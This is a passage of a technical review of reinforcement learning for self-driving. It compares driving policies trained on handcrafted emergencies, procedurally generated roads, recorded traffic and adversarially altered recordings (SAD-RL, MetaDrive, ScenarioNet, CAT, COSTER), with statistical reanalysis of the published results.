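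The policies are also not very good at emergencies. Random actions solved more than half of the braking scenarios, and even the mixed policy failed in 61 of 200 cut-ins. The policy trained only on cut-ins had the same 69.5% success rate on them, which may mean that many of the remaining cases have no solution with these five manoeuvres and a slow pilot. An exhaustive search over manoeuvres would show whether those cases can be solved. Until then, the experiment is evidence of how weakly trained policies transfer, and a policy that had mastered all three emergencies might transfer differently.

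### What fifty scenarios can show

The intervals in the table are *Wilson intervals*. For an observed success rate $\hat p$ in $n$ independent tests, the interval is

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \;\pm\; z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}},$$

with $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence. It stays between 0 and 100% and works reasonably well for small samples and for rates near either end. With $n = 50$, a score of 92% is compatible with true rates from about 81% to 97%, and 70% with rates from about 56% to 81%. These two intervals only just miss each other. The interval for random actions, 50% to 76%, overlaps heavily with that of the emergency-trained policy.

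All policies drove the same 50 scenarios, so a paired comparison would be more informative. It counts only how often each of two policies succeeded where the other failed. The exact McNemar test then gives the probability $p$ of a split at least this uneven if neither policy were better. The test needs results for each scenario, which Abdelhamid and colleagues don't report, but their totals limit what those results could be.

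For example, the baseline failed in 4 scenarios, so the policy trained on all three emergency types can have succeeded where the baseline failed in at most 4. Since the baseline had 11 more successes, the scenarios where only one of the two succeeded must split between 11–0 and 15–4 in the baseline's favour. The first split gives $p = 0.001$ and the second $p = 0.019$. The same calculation for other pairs gives the following ranges.

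| Comparison on highD | Successes out of 50 | Possible values of $p$ |
|---|---|---|
| Maintain baseline and all three types | 46 and 35 | 0.001–0.019 |
| Maintain baseline and all three with easy scenarios | 46 and 38 | 0.008–0.077 |
| Maintain baseline and all three with easy scenarios and highD | 46 and 41 | 0.06–0.27 |
| Maintain baseline and highD only | 46 and 44 | 0.50–0.75 |
| highD only and all three types | 44 and 35 | 0.004–0.078 |
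| All three types and random | 35 and 32 | 0.25 or more |

The policy trained only on emergencies did worse than the baseline, by a margin that chance in the choice of scenarios would not easily explain. It is probably also worse than the highD-trained policy, but the published totals can't confirm that. The other differences from the baseline may be due to chance, and so may the emergency-trained policy's lead over random actions.

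The 50 recordings also could not have shown convincingly that training made a car better than one that does nothing, though they could have shown that it made the car worse. Even a perfect policy would have beaten this baseline in only 4 scenarios, and a 4–0 split gives $p = 0.125$.

### Did the policy learn to intervene needlessly?

Abdelhamid attributes the poor result on highD to the choice of training scenarios. Inaction always ended in a crash during training, so the policy learned that doing nothing is always the worst decision. Theory predicts this overreaction in a policy trained only on emergencies.

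Part of this explanation follows from the totals. Under log replay every policy faces the same traffic, and the baseline failed in only 4 scenarios, while the emergency-trained policy failed in 15. In at least 11 of those 15, keeping lane and speed would have avoided failure, so the cause was either the policy's own manoeuvres or, if the baseline drove without the shield, the shield's braking.

It is less certain why the policy intervened. By the same subtraction, random actions caused at least 14 needless failures, even though a random policy has learned nothing about inaction. A policy could also do badly because the recorded scenarios are unfamiliar and its choices there are close to arbitrary. For example, the observation in SAD-RL includes the identification number of the current road segment. If the converted highD roads use numbers that never occurred in the handcrafted set, that input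 has no useful meaning for the policy.

Another possibility is that the policy learned a narrower habit of moving left early. When Abdelhamid trained one policy on a single braking scenario and another on a single cut-in, each solved the other's scenario, because moving to the left lane and driving on worked in both. This habit would work well in many handcrafted emergencies, but on a recorded motorway the policy may pull out in front of a faster car that is only a replay and can't brake in response. If this habit is the cause, failures should follow left lane changes in particular, whereas a general aversion to inaction would also produce needless braking and timeouts.

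The experiment with easy scenarios was meant to test the explanation. Adding them raised the highD score from 70% to 76%, as predicted, but this is a difference of 3 scenarios out of 50, and $p$ is at least 0.25 however the results are paired. Scores on the emergencies also rose, from 74.5% to 86% for braking leaders and from 54% to 60% for cut-outs. The policy may have become better at driving in general, with no particular gain in restraint.

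Liu and Feng treat ordinary episodes as noise, so by their argument, replacing some emergencies with easy scenarios should have slowed learning. Here it seems to have helped, perhaps because an untrained policy can earn its first rewards more easily in easy scenarios. The gain on braking leaders is too large to be explained by a lucky choice of test scenarios, but it could be due to luck in training.

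A few additional measurements would go a long way towards settling the question:

- The policy could drive new easy handcrafted scenarios. These have the same roads and the same encoding as its training set, so frequent failures there would point to overreaction and rule out unfamiliar inputs as the main cause. The scenarios already exist.
- A log of the chosen manoeuvres in the 46 recordings that the baseline solves would show how often the policy intervened, which manoeuvre it chose, and whether a collision or a timeout followed. Abdelhamid plots collisions and timeouts for each policy, but not what led to them.
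- In each failed recording, the experimenter could replace the policy's first intervention with "keep lane and speed" and run the rest again. If the car then usually arrives, that intervention was the problem.
- Several policies could train for the same number of steps with 0%, 25%, 50% and 75% easy scenarios, with repeated runs at each level. If Abdelhamid is right, needless interventions should fall steadily as the share rises, even among policies that are equally good at emergencies.

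### Single runs and unequal training

Each row of the table is probably a single training run. Nothing indicates that the rates are averages over random seeds (the starting values that determine the chance elements of training). Abdelhamid reports fixing the seed after an early check on one scenario, where four seeds gave similar results, and the ranking of the policies in the thesis matches the table. Abdelhamid and colleagues did train with ten seeds, but in a separate experiment that compared the learning curves of the four algorithms over a million steps on the combined training set. The intervals and $p$ values above allow for luck in which scenarios ended up in the test, but training with another seed could shift any score by an unknown amount.

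The amount of training also differed. The policies for single emergency types and the highD policy each trained for a million steps. The policy for all three types trained for a million steps on braking leaders and cut-ins, then another million on all three types. The mixed policy started from the policy trained with easy scenarios and added another million steps, for about three million in total. It also trained on 3,300 scenarios, compared with 300 for the highD policy.

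It is hard to judge how much mixing helped, because the team also trained the policy for another million steps when it added highD to the training set. The score rose from 60% to 75% on cut-outs and from 86% to 94.5% on braking lead vehicles. But only 300 of the 3,300 training scenarios were recorded, and a random sample of highD contains few emergencies of these kinds. The extra practice on the handcrafted scenarios seems a more likely cause of the improvement. The team doesn't report the right control, which would have been to continue training for a million steps without highD.

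### From recordings to emergencies

Transfer in the opposite direction, from recordings to emergencies, was poor. The policy trained only on highD solved 52% of braking scenarios, against 53% for random actions, and 16% of cut-outs, against 24.5%. It did better than random only on cut-ins, with 61.5% against 46%, and there it also beat the policies trained only on braking leaders or only on cut-outs. Abdelhamid and colleagues conclude that recordings alone aren't enough to train a policy that has to cope with emergencies.

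This result is unsurprising given the training set. If the 300 training recordings resembled the 50 test recordings, doing nothing would have failed in only about 8% of them, or about 24 scenarios, leaving the policy few examples from which to learn emergency driving. A larger set of recordings, or 300 chosen for difficulty, might have given a different result.

The highD policy still solved about half of the braking scenarios. The maintain baseline solved none, so the policy can't simply have learned to do nothing, but it scored almost the same there as random actions. Perhaps training on calm traffic rarely penalised stray lane changes, so the policy kept making some, and these happened to work when a car ahead braked. The shield may also have contributed.

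### A similar test at sea

The SAD-RL test changes both the source of the scenarios, which now come from a recording, and their criticality, since most are no longer emergencies. In *Provable Traffic Rule Compliance in Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Open Sea*, Krasowski and Althoff (2024) hold criticality constant. They trained policies for a container ship on handcrafted encounters and tested them on new handcrafted encounters and on critical ones taken from recorded ship tracks.

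They built 2,000 encounters between two ships and used 70% of them for training. The ships start roughly 2,000 to 3,500 metres from the point where they would come closest. The other ship holds an almost steady course and speed and, as in SAD-RL, doesn't react.

Three policies learned from these encounters. The first received a penalty for collisions but no guidance on traffic rules. The second also had a reward term for following the international collision regulations. The third had both terms and could choose only actions that a verification program had found to comply with the rules. For instance, if the regulations require the ship to hold its course and speed, the program allows only that action. When a collision becomes imminent, a separate emergency controller takes over.

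Krasowski and Althoff report that the restricted policy never collided in the critical encounters, always followed the formalised rules and had a high goal-reaching rate. The two unrestricted policies often collided and broke rules even after training. This overall result doesn't show how much worse either unrestricted policy did on recorded encounters than on handcrafted ones, which would be the best measure of how well the learned skill transferred. The restricted policy is less informative about transfer because the program would enforce the rules even for an untrained policy.

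The restriction prevents one kind of error that SAD-RL allows. A ship that must hold its course can't turn away needlessly, however often turning was rewarded in training. But the rule applies only once the two ships are on a collision course. Before that, the policy may choose any normal manoeuvre, and we can't tell from a test made up of critical encounters how it would behave on an ordinary voyage.

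## Generated roads against real ones: controlled training comparisons

The emergencies in SAD-RL take place on roads and at speeds that an engineer chose, and they are more dangerous than the traffic in motorway recordings. Procedurally generated scenarios help to separate the effects of these two differences, because most of them contain no emergency. If a policy trained on them still drives badly in recorded scenarios, a lack of calm traffic in training can't be the reason.

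Between 2021 and 2023, three experiments each trained some policies on generated scenarios and others on recorded ones, then tested them all on the same set of recorded scenarios. In all three, training on generated roads alone worked poorly. The results conflict on whether adding generated roads to recorded ones helps.

The experiments are not fully independent. Quanyi Li, Zhenghao Peng, Lan Feng and Bolei Zhou worked on all of them, and every experiment uses the same simulator and road generator. Any peculiarity of that generator could affect every result.

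### Building a road block by block

The generator is part of *MetaDrive*, a lightweight driving simulator (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2021). It has seven types of road block: straight, curve, ramp, fork, roundabout, T-junction and four-way crossing. Each type has adjustable parameters, such as the number of lanes, their width and the curvature. Each block also has one or more *sockets*, short straight ends where the program can attach another block to make a map.

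1. It picks a block type at random, with equal chances for each, and draws random values for the parameters.
2. It picks a socket on the new block and one on the existing road, and rotates the new block until the two line up.
3. It checks whether the new block would cross any existing road. If not, it attaches the block. Otherwise it discards the block and tries another, up to a fixed number of attempts.
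4. If all attempts fail, it removes the last block it attached and continues from there.
5. It stops when the map has the required number of blocks.

Rules then place cars on the map, and the IDM drives them. The number of maps is unlimited, but every map is built from the same seven shapes, so the maps are less varied than they are numerous. Handcrafted cut-ins have the same limitation.

### One hundred selected Waymo cases

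Li and colleagues first measured how well policies generalise to new maps from the same generator. They used two algorithms, proximal policy optimization (PPO) and soft actor-critic (SAC), and trained each policy with five random seeds. A policy trained on a single map drove much worse on new maps than on that map. As the number of training maps grew, success on new maps rose until it matched success on the training maps.

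The improvement disappeared when the PPO policies were tested on 100 scenarios from Waymo. Policies trained on many generated maps did no better there than policies trained on few. Extra maps make the training set more representative of the training distribution $q$, but they don't bring $q$ any closer to the test distribution $p$.

In a separate experiment, Li and colleagues trained SAC on each of five sets of 100 scenarios, with 0%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 100% taken from Waymo and the rest from the generator. As the recorded share increased, success on the Waymo test rose but success in training fell. They take the drop in training success as a sign that recorded scenarios are harder to learn.

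These results don't show what was wrong with the generated scenarios, because both the roads and the traffic behavior change when a policy moves from generated maps to Waymo maps. On generated maps, the other cars follow the IDM and respond to the ego vehicle, while on Waymo maps they replay their logs and don't respond.

People selected the 100 test scenarios by hand, whereas the training scenarios came from the raw data. When Li and colleagues trained policies on more than 100 recorded scenarios, the success rate was slightly higher in the test than in training. They suspect this is because the raw data contains noisy and invalid cases. Removing such cases from the test should help all policies, so it doesn't obviously favour those trained on recordings, but the scores may not hold for the Waymo dataset as a whole. With only 100 test scenarios, a score of 60% also has a 95% confidence interval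 from about 50% to 69%, although comparisons between policies are somewhat more precise because all of them drove the same scenarios.

### Forty thousand scenarios and a time limit

Li and colleagues repeated the comparison on a much larger scale in ScenarioNet. They took about 50,000 twenty-second scenarios from nuPlan's Boston recordings and generated 50,000 more with the MetaDrive generator, using two blocks per map to keep the drives about as long as the recorded ones. They used 40,000 scenarios from each source for training and tested on 5,000 other nuPlan scenarios.

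Before training any policy, the researchers checked whether a neural network represents generated and recorded scenarios differently. They passed 1,000 scenarios from each source through a network trained to generate traffic, then plotted its internal representations so that similar scenarios lie close together. The generated scenarios formed clusters well away from the recorded ones, except for two generated junctions. The nuPlan and Waymo recordings also differed somewhat from each other. The plot confirms that a program could tell the sources apart, but such differences do not necessarily affect driving.

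Li and colleagues trained the policies with PPO and a *curriculum*, a fixed order of scenarios from easy to hard. They calculated a scenario's difficulty by multiplying the length of the recorded drive by the total curvature of its path. They then sorted each training set into 100 levels of 400 scenarios, and a policy moved up a level once it succeeded in 75% of the current level's scenarios. They ran every experiment with five random seeds.

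The policy had to follow the recorded car's path and reach its end in time. It received ten points along the path, two metres apart. An episode failed if the ego vehicle strayed more than 2.5 metres from the path or took over 50 simulation steps longer than the original driver. At ten steps per second, that allows 25 seconds for a 20-second drive, so the ego vehicle must average at least 80% of the original speed. Collisions reduced the reward but didn't end the episode, and an ego vehicle that hit something and still arrived counted as a success. This makes the success rate here more lenient than the goal-reaching rate used elsewhere.

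Policies trained on nuPlan reached the goal more often than those trained on generated roads, which failed mainly by running out of time. The policies trained on generated roads drove slowly and tended to wait until other cars were far away. Li and colleagues conclude that these policies never learned to drive at high speed.

The design of the generated scenarios is a likely reason for the gap. They had a density of 15 vehicles per 100 metres, and the reference drives came from an IDM-controlled car. If that car moved slowly through dense traffic, the time limit in training was generous, and a slow policy could still succeed. A stricter time limit or lighter traffic might have removed much of the gap without any recordings.

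Abdelhamid blamed SAD-RL's needless interventions on a training set in which inaction always led to a crash. The generated scenarios here weren't built as emergencies, yet the policies were too cautious on recorded roads. Excessive caution is therefore weak evidence that a policy has trained on too many emergencies.

### Why the mixture won

In ScenarioNet, the policy trained on 20,000 generated and 20,000 recorded scenarios had the highest success rate and left its path least often. Li and colleagues attribute this to extra practice at steering, since nearly every generated scenario has a bend, compared with about 20% of the recorded ones.

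The explanation is plausible, but the mixed policy also trained for four times as long, 80 million steps against 20 million. If every scenario takes the same number of steps and comes up equally often, bends make up about 60% of practice in the mixture and 20% in the nuPlan set. The mixed policy would then have had about twelve times as much practice on bends as the nuPlan policy, with a factor of three from the mixture and a factor of four from the longer training.

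The nuPlan set already contained roughly 8,000 drives with bends. That is probably enough examples for a policy to learn to steer round a corner, though it may well need more practice. Training the nuPlan policy for 80 million steps would show how much of the advantage came from the generated roads. The mixed training in SAD-RL has the same problem, because Abdelhamid and colleagues also gave their mixed policy extra steps.

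When Li and colleagues trained on nuPlan without the curriculum, the policy did poorly even on its training scenarios. A weak result for recorded data can therefore come from a training procedure that can't make use of it. In the mixed set, the difficulty score probably put many straight recorded drives in the early levels and long, winding generated roads in the later ones. If so, mixing the two sources changed the order of the training scenarios as well as their content.

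### Separating roads from traffic

Generated scenarios differ from recordings in both roads and traffic. *TrafficGen* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2022) provides a partial way to separate these two differences. TrafficGen is a neural network that learns from Waymo recordings how to fill a recorded map with new traffic.

The generator divides the lanes into small regions and estimates how likely each is to contain a car. It picks a region, samples the car's exact position, heading, speed and size, and updates its estimates before placing the next car. Once all the cars are in place, it predicts several possible paths for each, picks one, and follows it briefly before predicting again. Predicting every second instead of once for the whole nine-second drive reduced the share of generated vehicles that collide from 7.5% to 4.9%.

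Feng and colleagues trained PPO policies on four sets of 1,000 scenarios and tested them on 100 recorded Waymo scenarios with new maps. In the simulator, other cars follow their recorded or generated paths, but the IDM adjusts their speed so that they can brake for the ego vehicle. The table gives averages and standard deviations over five seeds. The last column shows collisions per episode, where each time step in which the ego vehicle touches something counts as one collision.

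| Training set | Roads | Traffic | Success rate | Collision count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded | Waymo | Waymo | 0.60 ± 0.11 | 3.65 ± 0.71 |
| Rule-generated | MetaDrive blocks | Rules and IDM | 0.31 ± 0.04 | 2.82 ± 0.71 |
| Model-generated | Waymo | TrafficGen | 0.62 ± 0.06 | 3.01 ± 0.26 |
| Model-generated, denser | Waymo | TrafficGen, more cars | 0.61 ± 0.04 | 2.14 ± 0.32 |

Replacing recorded traffic with model-generated traffic on real roads made no visible difference to success, while replacing both the roads and the traffic with rule-generated ones halved it. A *Welch t-test*, which compares two averages whose spreads may differ, gives $p \approx 0.7$ for the 2-point gap between recorded and model-generated training and $p \approx 0.003$ for the 29-point gap between recorded and rule-generated training. These values account for random variation in training but not for the choice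 of the 100 test scenarios.

The experiment does not show whether the roads caused the loss, because the rule-generated set also has simpler traffic. Including rule-driven cars on Waymo roads would have separated the two effects, and it would have been easy because MetaDrive already supports that combination.

The model-generated rows also involve more real data than is apparent from the table, because TrafficGen was trained on 50,000 Waymo scenarios before it generated these 1,000. The comparison shows that a policy can benefit from many recordings indirectly, through scenarios generated by a model trained on them, but not that 1,000 scenarios are enough without those recordings.

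Collisions also didn't end an episode in this test, so a success can include a crash. The policy trained on rule-generated scenarios had a lower collision count than the one trained on recordings, but possibly only because many of its drives ended early when it left the road. The denser traffic gave a clearer safety benefit, lowering the collision count from 3.65 to 2.14 ($p \approx 0.006$) with no loss of success. For model-generated traffic at normal density, the improvement could be due to chance ($p \approx 0.12$).

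A later experiment by two members of the same group supports the view that traffic matters less than roads for policies at this level. In *SceneStreamer*, Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025) used TD3, which like SAC reuses stored experience, to train policies on 500 Waymo scenarios with either the recorded traffic or traffic from a newer generative model. They tested the policies on 100 other scenarios under log replay. The policy trained with recorded traffic succeeded in 72.4% of them (standard deviation 6 points), and the best of five versions with generated traffic succeeded in 76.2% (standard deviation 4 points), so the gain is small at most.

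Peng and colleagues describe the improvement as consistent across all measures, but in their own figures, four of the five versions left the road more often than the policy trained on replayed traffic, and one had more collisions per episode.

The policy trained on replayed traffic left the road in 29% of test scenarios and collided in only 3%. Better traffic can do little to improve it, since its main difficulty is staying on the road. Training on roads with more bends might help, as it seems to have done in ScenarioNet.

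The experiment also tests the prediction that a policy trained among cars that make room for it will collide more under log replay. In the best version, the generated traffic responded to the policy's driving, yet the policy's collision rate under replay was 2.6%, compared with 3.1% for the policy trained on replay. There were so few collisions in the 100 scenarios that the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

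### Roads that a model learned from recordings

*Scenario Dreamer* (2025) describes a generative model that learned from Waymo and nuPlan to produce both the lanes and the cars of a scene, rather than building roads from a kit of seven blocks. One experiment tested transfer in the reverse direction, from recorded scenes to generated ones. PPO policies trained on 100 recorded Waymo scenes, then drove in either 250 recorded or 250 generated scenes, with five seeds. A learned model of driver behaviour controlled the other cars in both sets.

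The policies succeeded in 59.4% of the recorded scenes and in 59.8% of generated scenes with routes of the same average length, 55 metres. Roads that imitate recorded ones were about as hard for these policies as the recorded roads. This suggests that the problem with MetaDrive's roads is what the blocks leave out, not simply that the roads are artificial, but it doesn't establish that training on imitations would work as well as training on recorded roads.

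When the generated routes were 100 metres long, success fell to 38.2%. Most of this drop follows from distance alone. If the chance of failure per metre is constant, a policy that completes 59.8% of 55-metre routes should complete

$$0.598^{100/55} \approx 39\%$$

of 100-metre routes, which is almost exactly the observed rate. Success rates on two sets of scenarios are therefore comparable only if the routes are about equally long. This affects any comparison of a policy's scores on generated and recorded roads. In ScenarioNet, for example, the generated drives were longer on average than the recorded ones, so the same driving skill would produce a lower score on them.

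### Why one experiment favours recordings and the other a mixture

In both MetaDrive and ScenarioNet, training only on recordings beat training only on generated roads. Their results differ on whether replacing half the recordings with generated scenarios helps.

| | MetaDrive | ScenarioNet |
|---|---|---|
| Size of each training set | 100 | 40,000 |
| Recordings | Waymo | nuPlan, Boston only |
| Learning algorithm | SAC | PPO with a curriculum |
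| Traffic on recorded roads | Log replay | Cars behind the ego vehicle react |
| Test scenarios | 100, selected by people | 5,000, set aside from the same data |
| Best training set | All recorded | Half recorded, half generated |

The size of the training set is probably the main reason. Let $f(n)$ be the success rate after training on $n$ recordings, and $g$ the improvement from adding $k$ generated scenarios to the remaining $n-k$ recordings. Replacing $k$ recordings then pays off only if

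$$g > f(n) - f(n-k).$$

The right-hand side is what the policy loses by giving up the recordings, and with 100 scenarios this loss is large. Li and colleagues found in MetaDrive that success on the Waymo test was still rising with the number of recordings, so cutting from 100 to 50 removes recordings the policy still needs. By contrast, halving a set of 40,000 still leaves 20,000. In *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025), which uses a different training method, 10,000 Waymo scenarios were enough to remove any significant gap between training and test scores. Beyond such a point, the policy learns little from another recording, so even a modest benefit from extra bends can outweigh the loss.

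The traffic model could shift the results in the same direction. In MetaDrive, the policy trained among cars that responded to it in every generated scenario in the mixture, but the test cars ignored it. In ScenarioNet, the cars behind the ego vehicle reacted on recorded roads as well, so a policy that had learned to drive slowly on generated roads was less likely to be hit from behind, though it could still run out of time.

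How test selection affected the results is harder to judge. ScenarioNet's nuPlan policies were trained and tested on drives from the same city, which should have given them an advantage over policies trained on the mixture, but the latter did better. In MetaDrive, the people who chose the test cases may have preferred clean, typical scenes, where unusual road shapes matter less. That would make generated roads look less useful than they are, but there is no direct evidence of it.

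One experiment could settle most of this by training policies with 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% recorded scenarios at several total sizes, from 100 to 40,000 scenarios, while keeping the number of training steps and the traffic model the same. If the number of scenarios is the reason, the best share of recorded scenarios should fall as the total grows.

### What a generated scenario is worth

A mixing ratio means little without the number of recordings behind it. *Cosmos-Drive-Dreams* (2025) provides figures for both, though for a different kind of learning. The model there learns to predict a driver's path from video, and its score is the distance between the predicted and actual paths. Three training sets reach the same error:

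- 60,000 real clips
- 50,000 real clips and half as many synthetic ones
- 39,000 real clips and three times as many synthetic ones

In the second set, 25,000 synthetic clips make up for 10,000 missing real ones, or 2.5 for each. Going from the second set to the third saves another 11,000 real clips but takes 92,000 more synthetic ones, about 8.4 for each. A few synthetic clips can replace each of the first real ones removed, but the number needed rises quickly. The exact rates don't carry over to reinforcement learning, where the policy's own actions affect the situations it encounters next. The pattern of diminishing returns may well carry over, because in both cases the synthetic data can supply only certain kinds of variety.

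More recently, *Closed Loop Dynamic Driving Data Mixture for Real-Synthetic Co-Training* (2026), also on imitation learning, keeps all the real data and selects a fixed number of synthetic scenes to add, based on how well the policy drives in simulation. If the explanation about bends is right, ScenarioNet's mixture worked in a similar way by accident, because the recordings had too few curved roads and the generator happened to produce almost only curved ones. A generator that produced mostly straight roads would presumably have added nothing at the same ratio.

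### Synthetic roads with far more training

Li and colleagues concluded in ScenarioNet that training on real-world data is necessary to close the gap to recorded roads, but results from 2026 suggest that this claim is too strong. In *TerraZero*, Wu, Rangesh and colleagues (2026) trained a policy on nuPlan's road maps without recorded movements. The program places the cars at random and adds rule-driven vehicles, crossing pedestrians, roadworks and crashed cars. This is close to the combination of real roads and artificial traffic that the TrafficGen experiment lacked, although copies of the policy also drive many of the cars.

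On val14, a standard set of recorded nuPlan scenarios with reactive traffic, the policy scored 94.19 out of 100. The score combines progress, collisions, comfort and other measures. Wu and colleagues list 93.8 for Gigaflow, an earlier system trained without real traffic on variants of synthetic maps from the CARLA simulator. Gigaflow's high score suggests that artificial roads are not a serious obstacle in themselves.

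The two systems differ in their networks, training procedures and traffic, so the gap of 0.4 points doesn't measure the value of real roads. Both also trained on a far larger scale than the policies of 2021 to 2023, with much more variation in how vehicles behave. Wu and colleagues varied each vehicle's size, acceleration and steering response from episode to episode, and let the policy observe the current driving characteristics. They also made goals and routes appear in the test as they had in training. In the early comparisons, even 40,000 block-built scenarios with IDM traffic prepared policies poorly for recorded traffic, and the newer scores suggest that much of this deficit arose because the training was so narrow.

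## Training on dangerous situations made from recordings

In the experiments with generated roads, the road and the traffic mostly changed together, so it was unclear which caused a poor score on recordings. Altered recordings avoid much of this problem because the researcher keeps the recorded road and initial traffic, and changes the path of one other vehicle until it threatens the ego vehicle. Policies trained on the altered and unaltered versions of the same scenes then differ mainly in how much danger they faced in training.

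The SAD-RL policies trained only on handcrafted emergencies drove worse on ordinary motorway recordings than a car that does nothing. Training on recordings altered to be dangerous mostly doesn't have this effect, which suggests that danger alone wasn't the cause. Such training does worsen ordinary driving when the threats are crude or impossible to escape.

### How an ordinary recording becomes a threat

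In *CAT* (Closed-loop Adversarial Training), Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) repeatedly altered 500 Waymo scenes with complex interactions while a policy trained on them. "Closed-loop" here means that the threats change as the policy changes.

1. A program draws a scene at random and keeps its first second as recorded. Waymo's labels mark one road user in each scene as relevant to the ego vehicle, and this one becomes the attacker.
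2. A prediction network trained on real traffic proposes 32 paths that the attacker might take over the next eight seconds, each with a probability.
3. The program checks each path against the last five drives that the policy made in this scene, and notes when the two vehicles would touch.
4. It picks the path with the highest score, which combines how likely the path is and how likely it is to cause a collision.
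5. The simulator replays the scene with the attacker on its new path. The policy drives, learns from the result, and its drive joins the stored ones.

The score of path $i$ is

$$P_i \sum_{j=1}^{5} Q_j\,\alpha^{k_{ij}},$$

where $P_i$ is the predicted probability of the path, $Q_j$ is the probability of the policy's stored drive $j$, and $k_{ij}$ is the time step at which the two first touch. If they never touch, the term is zero. With $\alpha = 0.99$, early collisions count for more, because predictions become less reliable further ahead.

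The factor $P_i$ favours attacks that a real driver might make, but it is a weak safeguard. Every path without a collision scores zero, so if only one of the 32 paths leads to a crash, the program picks it even if it is very improbable.

CAT takes about 3 seconds to alter a scene. STRIVE, an earlier method that searches for an attack by repeated optimisation, takes about two and a half minutes, which is too slow to repeat over thousands of episodes. On 100 test scenes, CAT's attack hit a car that followed its recorded path 91% of the time and a trained reinforcement learning policy 69% of the time. The recorded path is always safe under ordinary log replay, but it usually leads to a crash in an altered scene, and CAT does not check whether another safe path exists.

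### Fewer crashes without slower driving

Zhang and colleagues trained policies in four ways on 400 of the scenes and tested them on the other 100, using both the recorded traffic and traffic altered by CAT. In the "rule-based" version, fixed rules overwrite the attacker's path. In the "fixed attacks" version, the program computes each attack only once, against the recorded ego drive. Route completion is the average progress along the route, which differs from the goal-reaching rate.

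| Training | Route completion, ordinary (%) | Crashes, ordinary (%) | Route completion, altered (%) | Crashes, altered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered recordings | 72.9 ± 2.1 | 19.9 ± 2.0 | 63.5 ± 1.5 | 43.3 ± 1.1 |
| Rule-based attacks | 62.4 ± 4.0 | 15.6 ± 2.0 | 56.7 ± 4.7 | 30.3 ± 3.3 |
| Fixed attacks | 68.9 ± 1.1 | 17.2 ± 1.8 | 63.5 ± 1.5 | 37.0 ± 1.7 |
| CAT | 72.5 ± 2.0 | 13.4 ± 0.9 | 67.6 ± 1.9 | 28.2 ± 1.6 |

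The policy trained with CAT crashed less on ordinary recordings and got just as far. Training on rule-based attacks also reduced crashes, but it lowered progress by more than 10 points, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to overly cautious driving. Both policies trained on attacks in the same recorded places, so the difference must come from the kind of attack.

CAT's policy did not become timid, whereas SAD-RL's policies apparently learned to intervene needlessly. One plausible reason is that CAT's training still contained a lot of normal driving. Attacks on a competent policy fail in roughly three scenes out of ten, and even a successful attack leaves some seconds in which the policy should carry on. In SAD-RL's emergencies, carrying on always ended in a crash. The reward may also have helped, since CAT rewards every metre of progress while SAD-RL rewards only arriving.

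The gain on ordinary scenes amounts to six or seven scenes in a hundred, so testing on another hundred could give a noticeably different figure. The results on altered scenes are harder to interpret because CAT tailors its attacks to each policy, so the four policies faced different tests, and only one of them had trained against this attacker. The published route completion for fixed attacks on altered scenes and its spread are also identical to those for unaltered recordings, which looks like a copying error.

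### Building the scenario backwards from the crash

CAT needs a vehicle that could plausibly reach the ego vehicle, and many recordings don't contain one. In *Safety-Critical Scenarios Emerge from Initial Scenes*, Wu, Wei and colleagues (2026) report that the ego vehicle never moves in 20% of Waymo's recorded slices, and that 30% open with no other road user within 10 metres. They generate a new opening scene instead, which is less useful than an altered recording for isolating danger.

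In *Collision Snapshot Guided Time-Reversed Safety-Critical Scenario Generation*, Kim and Choi (2026) keep the recorded scene and add one vehicle to it. Their method, COSTER, starts with the crash and generates the added vehicle's path backward from there.

A network trained on Waymo traffic first estimates, for each short stretch of lane, whether a vehicle is likely to be there and how fast it would be going. The program then chooses the moment of the crash. At each time step $t$, it averages the predicted speeds around the ego vehicle into one distribution $p_t$ and computes the entropy

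$$H_t = -\sum_i p_t(i)\log p_t(i),$$

where $i$ runs over ranges of speed. Entropy is high where many different speeds are plausible, and Kim and Choi cite traffic research that links it to collision risk. At the moment with the highest entropy, the program puts a new vehicle in the most likely nearby spot and slides it over until it touches the ego vehicle. A second network then reconstructs the new vehicle's path backwards in time, step by step, taking account of the surrounding cars. Because the procedure starts from contact, the new vehicle always hits an ego vehicle that drives as recorded.

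Kim and Choi trained reinforcement learning policies in MetaDrive on 1,000 scenarios from each of several methods, and on 1,000 unmodified Waymo scenarios as a control. They tested all the policies on 200 randomly chosen ordinary scenarios and on a hard set drawn from the most dangerous 20% of Waymo scenarios, according to a published risk score. Both test sets are real recordings, so no policy has the advantage of being tested against the attack method it trained on. SEAL and CAT redirect an existing vehicle, while Adv-BMT and COSTER insert a new one. Unlike COSTER, Adv-BMT inserts the vehicle at a random position relative to the ego vehicle and always at the same moment.

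| Training set | Ordinary: completed (%) | Ordinary: collision (%) | Ordinary: off road (%) | Hard: completed (%) | Hard: collision (%) | Hard: off road (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified recordings | 68 ± 3 | 17 ± 1 | 24 ± 2 | 30 ± 2 | 32 ± 3 | 32 ± 4 |
| CAT | 67 ± 5 | 18 ± 1 | 26 ± 2 | 29 ± 4 | 33 ± 3 | 34 ± 1 |
| SEAL | 69 ± 3 | 16 ± 1 | 26 ± 2 | 35 ± 1 | 27 ± 2 | 30 ± 3 |
| Adv-BMT | 64 ± 7 | 20 ± 2 | 29 ± 2 | 26 ± 2 | 38 ± 4 | 36 ± 1 |
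| COSTER, one path per threat | 71 ± 6 | 15 ± 3 | 23 ± 4 | 38 ± 4 | 24 ± 1 | 31 ± 2 |
| COSTER, five paths per threat | 73 ± 4 | 15 ± 1 | 22 ± 2 | 41 ± 2 | 22 ± 2 | 30 ± 3 |

The fairest comparison with the control is the version of COSTER with one path per threat, since the other version gives the policy extra variety. With the one-path version, the goal-reaching rate was 8 percentage points higher than the control's in the hard scenarios and 3 points higher in the ordinary ones.

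There is no sign that ordinary driving got worse. With 200 test scenarios, the 3-point gain has a 95% interval of roughly −6 to +12 points if the two results are treated as independent, so a small loss is still possible.

Nearly all of the gain on hard scenarios comes from fewer collisions. The policies still left the road in almost a third of these scenarios, however they were trained. As in SceneStreamer, changing the traffic apparently does little to keep a policy on the road.

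### Why CAT helped in one study and not in the other

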